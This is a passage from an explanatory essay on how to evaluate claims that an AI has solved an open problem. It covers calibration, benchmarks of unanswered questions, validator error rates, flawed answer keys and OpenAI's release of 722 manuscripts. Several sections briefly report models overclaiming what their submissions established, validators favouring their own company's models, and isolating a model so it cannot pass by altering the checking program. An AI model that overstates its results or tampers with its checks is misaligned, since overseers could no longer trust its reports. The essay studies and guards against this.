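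Carlsmith also thinks there may be no single correct way to extend ethical ideas to new cases. People may still want an AI to extend them as people would. To do that, it would need to learn something about human beings that mathematical ability doesn't guarantee. Dai replied that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their methods must be wrong, which leaves it unclear whose methods an AI should learn.

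The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes a more optimistic view in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). Evolution never rewarded people for correct philosophical beliefs. It favoured those who survived and had children, which made people intelligent, and some later used that intelligence to do philosophy. If people now know a few philosophical truths, an ability that developed on practical problems has carried over to uncheckable ones, and the same might happen with AI. This is a good argument for anyone who believes that people do have such knowledge, but someone who doubts it will ask how anyone checked that those philosophical beliefs are true.

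Bentham's Bulldog describes a way AIs might improve on human philosophy. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, without requiring particular conclusions. This would produce AIs that are somewhat better philosophers than their graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on each generation of graders being able to recognise philosophy that is slightly better than what they could produce.

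People often can do this, as they did with Gettier's counterexamples, but the ladder works only if this succeeds every time. If each generation independently had a 90% chance of passing on sound judgement, the chance that ten in a row would do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A small bias could also grow as each generation taught it to the next. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AIs and trusting them where they agree, but acknowledges that good reasoning might lead to different conclusions. The best possible follower of Kant may be as good a philosopher as the best possible utilitarian. Even if several lines agree, that might be because they learned from the same human writing.

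Carl Shulman, who has long studied the effects of advanced AI, proposed another plan, which the essay calls arguably the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions, and another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the evidence slightly less well. Developers would see which constitution gave the best answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the AIs with that constitution questions nobody can check.

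Suppose two constitutions give the same answers to every question in physics and forecasting, but only one treats animal suffering as equal to human suffering. No number of checkable questions will distinguish them. Yudkowsky found a similar problem with labelled pictures. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions, and gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

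Shulman's plan would be more useful for rejecting ways of reasoning than for showing which one is right. If a constitution makes an AI ignore contrary evidence when forecasting elections, people have good reason not to use that constitution for ethics. They can discover this fault in the AI's reasoning without knowing the answer to any moral question.

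## How to judge a claim that an AI has solved an open problem

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars that would vibrate slightly when a wave passed. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. They concluded that Weber was wrong, but their bars could have been worse than his. To tell which bars worked, they needed to know whether waves strong enough for a bar to detect were reaching the Earth, and finding that out required a working bar.

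The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed scientists on both sides, called this problem the experimenter's regress. People trust a detector because it gives the right result, but they learn what the right result is from the detector. *Experimenter's Regress* (Voleti, 2021) compares this with an old problem in philosophy, that people need a method to tell true beliefs from false ones but need some true beliefs to test the method.

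Collins thought experiments alone could not break the circle, and that scientists escaped it by agreeing on other grounds. As *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* explains, Allan Franklin replied that physicists can calibrate an instrument independently of the result in dispute. For example, they can give a gravitational-wave detector's aluminium bar a small electrical push of known strength and see whether the detector registers it. If it doesn't, its failure to detect gravitational waves means little.

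Calibration assumes that the electrical push affects the bar much as a gravitational wave would. Weber accepted this kind of calibration, though Collins thought Weber could have defended his result for longer by rejecting it. But physicists can examine and debate this assumption, which they couldn't do with a circular argument. In 2010 a few members of LIGO, the collaboration that would first detect gravitational waves in 2015, secretly moved the mirrors in its detectors to imitate a wave. Their colleagues found the signal and drafted a paper about it before learning that it was a test.

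### Calibrating on solved problems

When an AI answers an open question, nobody has a known answer to check it against, so its users need other grounds for deciding whether to believe it. Weber's bars posed much the same problem. Users can test the AI on a problem that somebody has solved but whose answer the AI hasn't seen, much as an electrical push tested the bars.

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten such problems under the name First Proof. They had solved all ten but not published their solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, and notes that it is hard to establish whether a proof is correct without expert review. This is true even when the problem's author has a proof, because a correct proof can look nothing like the author's. OpenAI's models worked with feedback from experts, although the rules didn't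 allow human mathematical input, so the results were weaker evidence of what the models could do alone. For the second batch of problems, the organisers tested and graded four systems themselves.

Franklin's reply also applies to the Indus script. Raj and his collaborator could run their code on short texts in Linear B, without telling it that the language is Greek, and see whether Greek fits best. If it didn't, there would be little reason to believe the Tamil reading. A success would be encouraging but far from conclusive, since the Indus signs may work differently or may not record language at all.

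Calibration should also include false signals, because a check that passes every right answer is useless if it also passes most of the wrong ones. Raj's scrambled signs were one example. Garlapati's test with Japanese was more revealing, because the method could have produced a reading that looked convincing but that almost nobody would accept.

### Four tests in use

Researchers have built several tests of AI systems using questions with no known answers, or with answers the systems can't see. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that nobody had answered online, and *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from the research literature. *OEIS Open* uses conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and *Apodex Discovery* focuses on practical problems such as finding new uses for existing drugs.

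| Test | Problems | What counts as success | Best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UQ, by Nie and colleagues | 500 unanswered questions | AI validators pass the answer and people then confirm it | 15% passed the validators; people confirmed far fewer | Most answers that pass are wrong |
| *OEIS Open* | 492 conjectures | A formal proof of the conjecture or of its opposite | 30% at up to $50 each; 44% of a sample of 100 at up to $200 each | Few people had tried most of the conjectures |
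| OpenProblemBench, by Li and colleagues | 82 problems in mathematics and physics | Four AI evaluators judge the solution | 14.0% on average | The evaluators disagree, and may share mistakes |
| *Apodex Discovery* | 20 practical problems | A score against a hidden outcome or a substitute for it | 7% above the best published results in designing viruses for gene therapy | The substitute may differ from what people care about |

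These results can't be compared directly. A system that solves 30% of one collection may be worse than one that solves 14% of another, because the problems and the standards of success differ.

### What the validators missed

Nie and colleagues began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites in the Stack Exchange network, where users answer one another's questions. They kept questions that were at least two years old and had many views and votes. AI models and human reviewers then removed those that were vague, easy or a matter of opinion. Some of the remaining 500 may have been unanswered only because nobody had searched the web for long enough.

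A validator is a test that rules out wrong answers to a question whose right answer is unknown. The main validator in this study has three stages. An AI model first guesses what question an answer was meant for and compares its guess with the real question. It then checks the answer for mistakes in facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The model repeats each stage three times, and an answer has to pass every time.

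Nie and colleagues tested such validators on 500 answers to difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has a known answer key. The best validator combined two models. Its reported scores imply that 65 of the 500 answers were right, and that it passed 16 of these along with 24 wrong ones. So 40% of the answers it passed were right, and it rejected about three quarters of the right answers.

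The validator's verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, but a validator that rejected every answer would have been correct 87% of the time, because 435 of the answers were wrong. When right answers are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a validator. It is more useful to know how often the validator passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

Making a validator stricter didn't reliably help. With one model, going from three rounds to five lowered the share of passed answers that were right from 31% to 26%, and the validator also passed fewer of the right answers. Simple validators overrated answers from their own model or from models by the same company. Their rankings of models were also unreliable, since each of four models came first under at least one validator. A multi-stage validator removed most of this bias, and its ranking matched the true one.

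On the unsolved questions, 75 of the 500 answers from the best model, o3-pro, passed validation. Across all the models, at least one answer passed on 144 questions. People were able to check answers to 91 of these and accepted an answer to 10, or 11%, well below the 40% that the best validator achieved in calibration. The 11% probably understates how well the models did, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Many wrong answers cited works that don't exist, and the validator didn't look them up. Much stronger models have come out since, but the drop from 40% to 11% is still a reason for caution when applying a check to questions unlike those used to calibrate it.

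### Proofs that need no reviewer

*OEIS Open* avoids most of this trouble by accepting only formal proofs. The model writes its proof in one isolated container, a second container compiles it, and a third checks it against a clean copy of the conjecture. The model therefore can't pass by altering the checking program or changing a definition. When a different program rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs, the number of solved conjectures fell only from 147 to 144. The second program rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that the first couldn't finish checking.

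A model can also succeed by proving that the conjecture is false. This matters because people often don't know whether an open conjecture is true. In the test FrontierMath: Open Problems, a solution is usually an object such as a graph or a formula. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, and a model that correctly concluded this would get no credit.

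It is less clear how well the scores measure research ability. An AI wrote the formal statements, and some may not match the original conjectures. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no references or links. Most had probably attracted little attention, so many may have been open only because nobody had spent a week on them. By contrast, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes sorting open problems by significance, on the advice of mathematicians, because some results matter much more than others.

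A solve rate also depends on how much someone spends. In *OEIS Open*, it rose by roughly ten percentage points each time spending increased tenfold. A company that spends $50,000 on a problem can therefore report a solution that the same model would probably have missed on a $50 budget.

### Four evaluators

Most research can't yet be put in the form that *OEIS Open* requires, so Li and colleagues had AI models read the solutions. Seven models attempted 82 problems without internet access, and four evaluators independently judged each submission. The evaluators passed 15, 13, 9 and 9 of GPT-6 Astra's solutions, for an average of 11.5 out of 82, which is the 14.0% figure. All four passed eight of the solutions, and another seven were each passed by at least one evaluator, but not all.

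The highest figure came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also makes. This evaluator passed more solutions by each of the two OpenAI models than any other evaluator did, and fewer by each of the five models from other companies. For example, it passed one solution by GLM-5.3, while the others passed five or six. Favouritism like that found by Nie and colleagues would produce this pattern, but so would better judgement, if the OpenAI models' solutions were correct more often. Experts would have to read the disputed solutions to find out which explanation is right.

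A check can miss a mistake if it relies on the same wrong assumption as the original work. In one submission, on a problem about counting certain flows on one-sided surfaces, the model Kimi-K3 wrote a program to compute its answer and a second, simpler program to test the first. Both programs used the same incorrect convention, so they agreed. A separate mathematical identity that didn't depend on the convention revealed the mistake.

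Li and colleagues chose problems whose solutions would be relatively easy to check. In mathematics this led them to famous conjectures, such as Goldbach's from 1742, while many of the physics problems asked for an extension of a recent construction. According to one evaluator, GPT-6 Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems but only one of the 46 in mathematics. This difference reflects the choice of problems more than the model's ability in the two subjects.

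The evaluators also recorded whether submissions claimed more than they had established. They found between zero and seven such cases in GPT-6 Astra's 82 submissions, and between 25 and 76 for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The evaluators clearly didn't all apply the same standard, but a model's claim to have solved a problem is still much better evidence from some models than from others.

### Outcomes the solver can't see

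*Apodex Discovery* starts from 423 practical problems gathered across 561 industries, and its first release includes 20 of them. Some tasks have a known outcome that is kept hidden during the test. Others are prospective, so people score them as new evidence comes in. The outcome of a prospective task can't have been in the AI's training data, but it may take years to arrive.

When the real outcome is too slow or expensive to observe, the test measures something else instead. For example, nobody yet knows whether a design for a virus that carries a gene into a patient's cells would help the patient, so the test can score the design on laboratory measurements. As with drug tests on mice, the score is useful only to the extent that it predicts what happens in patients.

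A separate score measures how well the AI worked, including whether it considered alternatives, supported its claims with evidence and corrected its mistakes. The judge doesn't know which system did the work and can't see whether the final result was right, so a lucky success doesn't make careless work look good. But careful work can still lead to a wrong answer, so the score is better for finding weak investigations than for confirming discoveries. The Apodex team designed the test and entered its own system, so a result from an outside group is more convincing than the team's own 7% improvement.

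### When the answer key is wrong

Calibration depends on the known answers being right. If one is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong, as happened with one of the retinal photographs. Enough of these errors can make the worse of two models score higher.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Model A correctly answers 940 of the other 950 questions and all 50 with a wrong key, so it is right 99% of the time but scores 94%. Model B learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key. It correctly answers 920 of the 950 and 10 of the 50, and repeats the key's mistake on the other 40, so it is right 93% of the time but scores 96%.

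Experts can find many mistakes in an answer key by rechecking the questions on which a strong model disagrees with it. But this can only raise the model's score, because nobody checks the questions on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer. Experts therefore also need to recheck a random sample of the questions on which the two agree.

A program that checks answers can be wrong in the same way. *OEIS Open* reports that Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough. An AI might have solved either problem without anyone noticing. So a failure on an open problem also needs some scrutiny, especially if people use it as evidence that AI can't do something.

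### Measuring accuracy without the answers

People can sometimes measure how often a model is right without knowing any of the right answers. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions that no expert can answer, though experts can rule out some of the options. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

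Suppose each question has K options and exactly one is right. For each question, an expert names one wrong option, with every wrong option equally likely to be chosen. The expert's choice is hidden from the model. Let A be the model's unknown accuracy, and let r be the fraction of questions on which the model picks the named option.

1. When the model is right, it never picks the named option, because that option is wrong.
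2. When the model is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The chance that the expert named the same one is 1/(K − 1).
3. The model is wrong on a fraction 1 − A of the questions, so r = (1 − A)/(K − 1).
4. Rearranging gives A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

Suppose that on 100 of 1,000 four-option questions, the model picks the wrong option that the experts named, so r is 10%. Its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. The experts caught 100 mistakes and probably missed about 200 more because they had named a different wrong option. The estimate doesn't require identifying those 200 mistakes.

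The estimate is less precise than it would be if the experts knew all the right answers. In this example, chance would usually move it no more than about 6 percentage points from the true accuracy, compared with 3 points if they did. Getting the same precision takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many here, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

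The estimate depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and picks the same tempting option whenever it is wrong. If the experts always name the most absurd option, the model never picks it, so r is zero and the estimated accuracy is 100%. If they always name the tempting option, r is 30% and the estimate is only 10%. Experts free to choose would probably name whichever option is easiest to rule out, which would make the estimate too high.

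Yin and colleagues would deal with this by picking one option at random for each question and asking a specialist in that area whether it is the answer, so the specialist never chooses which option to rule out. If the specialist says no, the option becomes the named wrong one. If the specialist says yes, the question gets an ordinary label and goes into a separate set.

Specialists also have to be right when they rule out an option. Suppose the option they ruled out is the correct answer 5% of the time. A perfect model with four options would then pick it 5% of the time, and its estimated accuracy would be 85%, because the formula multiplies the specialists' mistakes by three, just as it does the model's.

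A program generated the named options in these tests from known answers, so the tests were a better check of the mathematics than of the specialists. On a set of medical exam questions, a model's accuracy was 92.66%, and the average estimate from 300 named options per run was 92.67%. On another test, with up to ten options per question, the average estimate was 77% and the accuracy was 78%, but the estimates from three separate runs had a standard deviation of over 12 points. Yin and colleagues also used this kind of feedback to choose between ways of organising AI agents, and the chosen designs did better than hand-designed ones. Wrong answers named by experts can therefore help improve a system as well as measure it.

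The method needs many questions, each with a short list of options that includes the right answer. It estimates how often a model is right but doesn't identify which of its answers are right. It could help a hospital decide how far to trust a diagnostic model, but it couldn't be used to check whether a proof about ζ(5) is correct or whether the Indus seals are in Tamil.

### What a second check adds

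Anyone relying on a single answer needs to know how likely it is to be right after passing the available checks, which depends on how common right answers were to begin with. Suppose an AI submits 500 solutions, of which 50 are right. A check that passes 90% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones would pass 45 of each. Half of the solutions that pass would be wrong, even though the check is correct 90% of the time.

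Suppose people then apply a second check that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It passes 90% of the 45 right solutions and 10% of the 45 wrong ones, or about 40 and 5. Of the solutions that pass both checks, 90% are right, but the two checks together have rejected about ten right ones.

If the second check makes mistakes on exactly the same solutions as the first, it passes the same 90, and half are still wrong. The two checks may instead share only some of their mistakes. If the second passes half of the wrong solutions that got through the first, and 90% of the right ones, about 64% of the solutions that pass both checks are right.

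The odds that a solution is right start at 50 to 450, or 1 to 9. If a check passes right solutions nine times as often as wrong ones, passing it multiplies the odds by nine. The odds are then even after one check, 9 to 1 after two independent checks, and 729 to 1 after four. If the four checks shared all their mistakes, the odds would still be even, because the last three would add no information.

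The eight solutions that all four OpenProblemBench evaluators passed might be almost certainly right, or barely more reliable than if one evaluator had read them, depending on how often the evaluators make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues recognise that agreement alone can't settle this, and recommend that experts review a sample without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. Another test is to give all the evaluators the same 100 solutions known to be wrong. If two evaluators each pass ten and their mistakes are independent, they should both pass only about one. If they pass the same ten, the second evaluator catches no errors that the first missed. Ten safety papers that depend on a single theory can share mistakes in the same way.

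The rule may also explain much of the gap between the validators' results in calibration and on the unsolved questions. In calibration, 13% of the answers were right before any checking. The best validator passed right answers about 4.5 times as often as wrong ones, so 40% of the answers it passed were right. If only 3% of the answers to the unsolved questions were right, about 12% of those the same validator passed would be right, close to the 11% that people confirmed. Harder problems get a smaller share of right answers, so a check has to be more accurate before a pass is strong evidence that an answer is right.

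### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. Unusually, the company also said how many problems it had given the model, which makes the release easier to assess. The total was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so OpenAI reported progress on roughly 9% of them. *OEIS Open* had criticised earlier announcements of AI results in mathematics, including OpenAI's ten from August, for omitting this number.

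The number of attempts matters because a model that attempts 4,000 problems has thousands of chances to produce a convincing mistake. If OpenAI's review let through 1% of the failed attempts, about 37 of the 372 results would be wrong, or one in ten. If it let through 5%, about 190 would be wrong, or half. These rates are only illustrations, and many failed attempts probably ended without a claimed proof. The same review would have let through very few wrong results if the model had attempted only 400 problems and solved most of them.

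Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on the same construction. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) adds that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs, correcting some statements and clarifying some assumptions.

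The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) is a poor estimate of how many manuscripts are wrong. Experts can find an obvious slip in one day, but they need far longer to read hundreds of research papers. Closer reading tends to find more errors, as OSVerify did in eleven OpenAI preprints. The manuscripts also aren't 722 independent results, since a single wrong sign led to all three withdrawals.

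Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. According to the Xena blog, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The code leaves out the main result in about 13% of those papers, so a program can probably confirm the main result in only about 39% of all the papers. A reader can reasonably believe those results once someone has checked that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. For the rest, it makes sense to wait until an expert who works on the problem has checked the proof, or at least until a system that OpenAI didn't build has done so.

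Checking the papers takes far more human effort than producing them did. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but an expert can easily spend weeks checking one difficult proof. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work, called the mass release a display of power, and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. The company replied that it welcomes scrutiny and corrects or withdraws papers when people find mistakes. Mathematics normally works this way, but it depends on enough people being willing to check. If nobody has read a paper, the fact that OpenAI hasn't withdrawn it is no evidence that it is right.

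### Questions to ask

Someone who reads that an AI has solved an open problem can learn a good deal by asking:

- **What exactly did the AI establish?** A company may announce the solution of a famous problem when the proof covers a special case, or when the formal statement is weaker than the one people cared about.
- **Why was the problem open?** Experts had tried for over a century to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many of the integer conjectures had probably had hardly any attention, and some "open" problems turn out to have an answer in an old paper.
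- **How many problems did the AI attempt, and at what cost?** One success in ten attempts and one in 4,000 call for different amounts of suspicion, unless a proof checker has settled the matter.
- **How often does the check pass wrong answers?** Someone should have tried it on answers known to be wrong, preferably convincing ones on similar problems.
- **Could all the checks be making the same mistake?** A formal proof together with an expert's reading of the statement is much better than several reviews by one company's models, because the proof checker and the expert look for different mistakes.
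- **How much did people contribute?** This has no bearing on whether the solution is right, but it does affect what anyone should expect the AI to do next time without them.
- **Who has looked since, and what did they find?** A claim that specialists have examined for six months deserves more confidence than one from yesterday, provided that they had access to the whole solution and some reason to look for faults.
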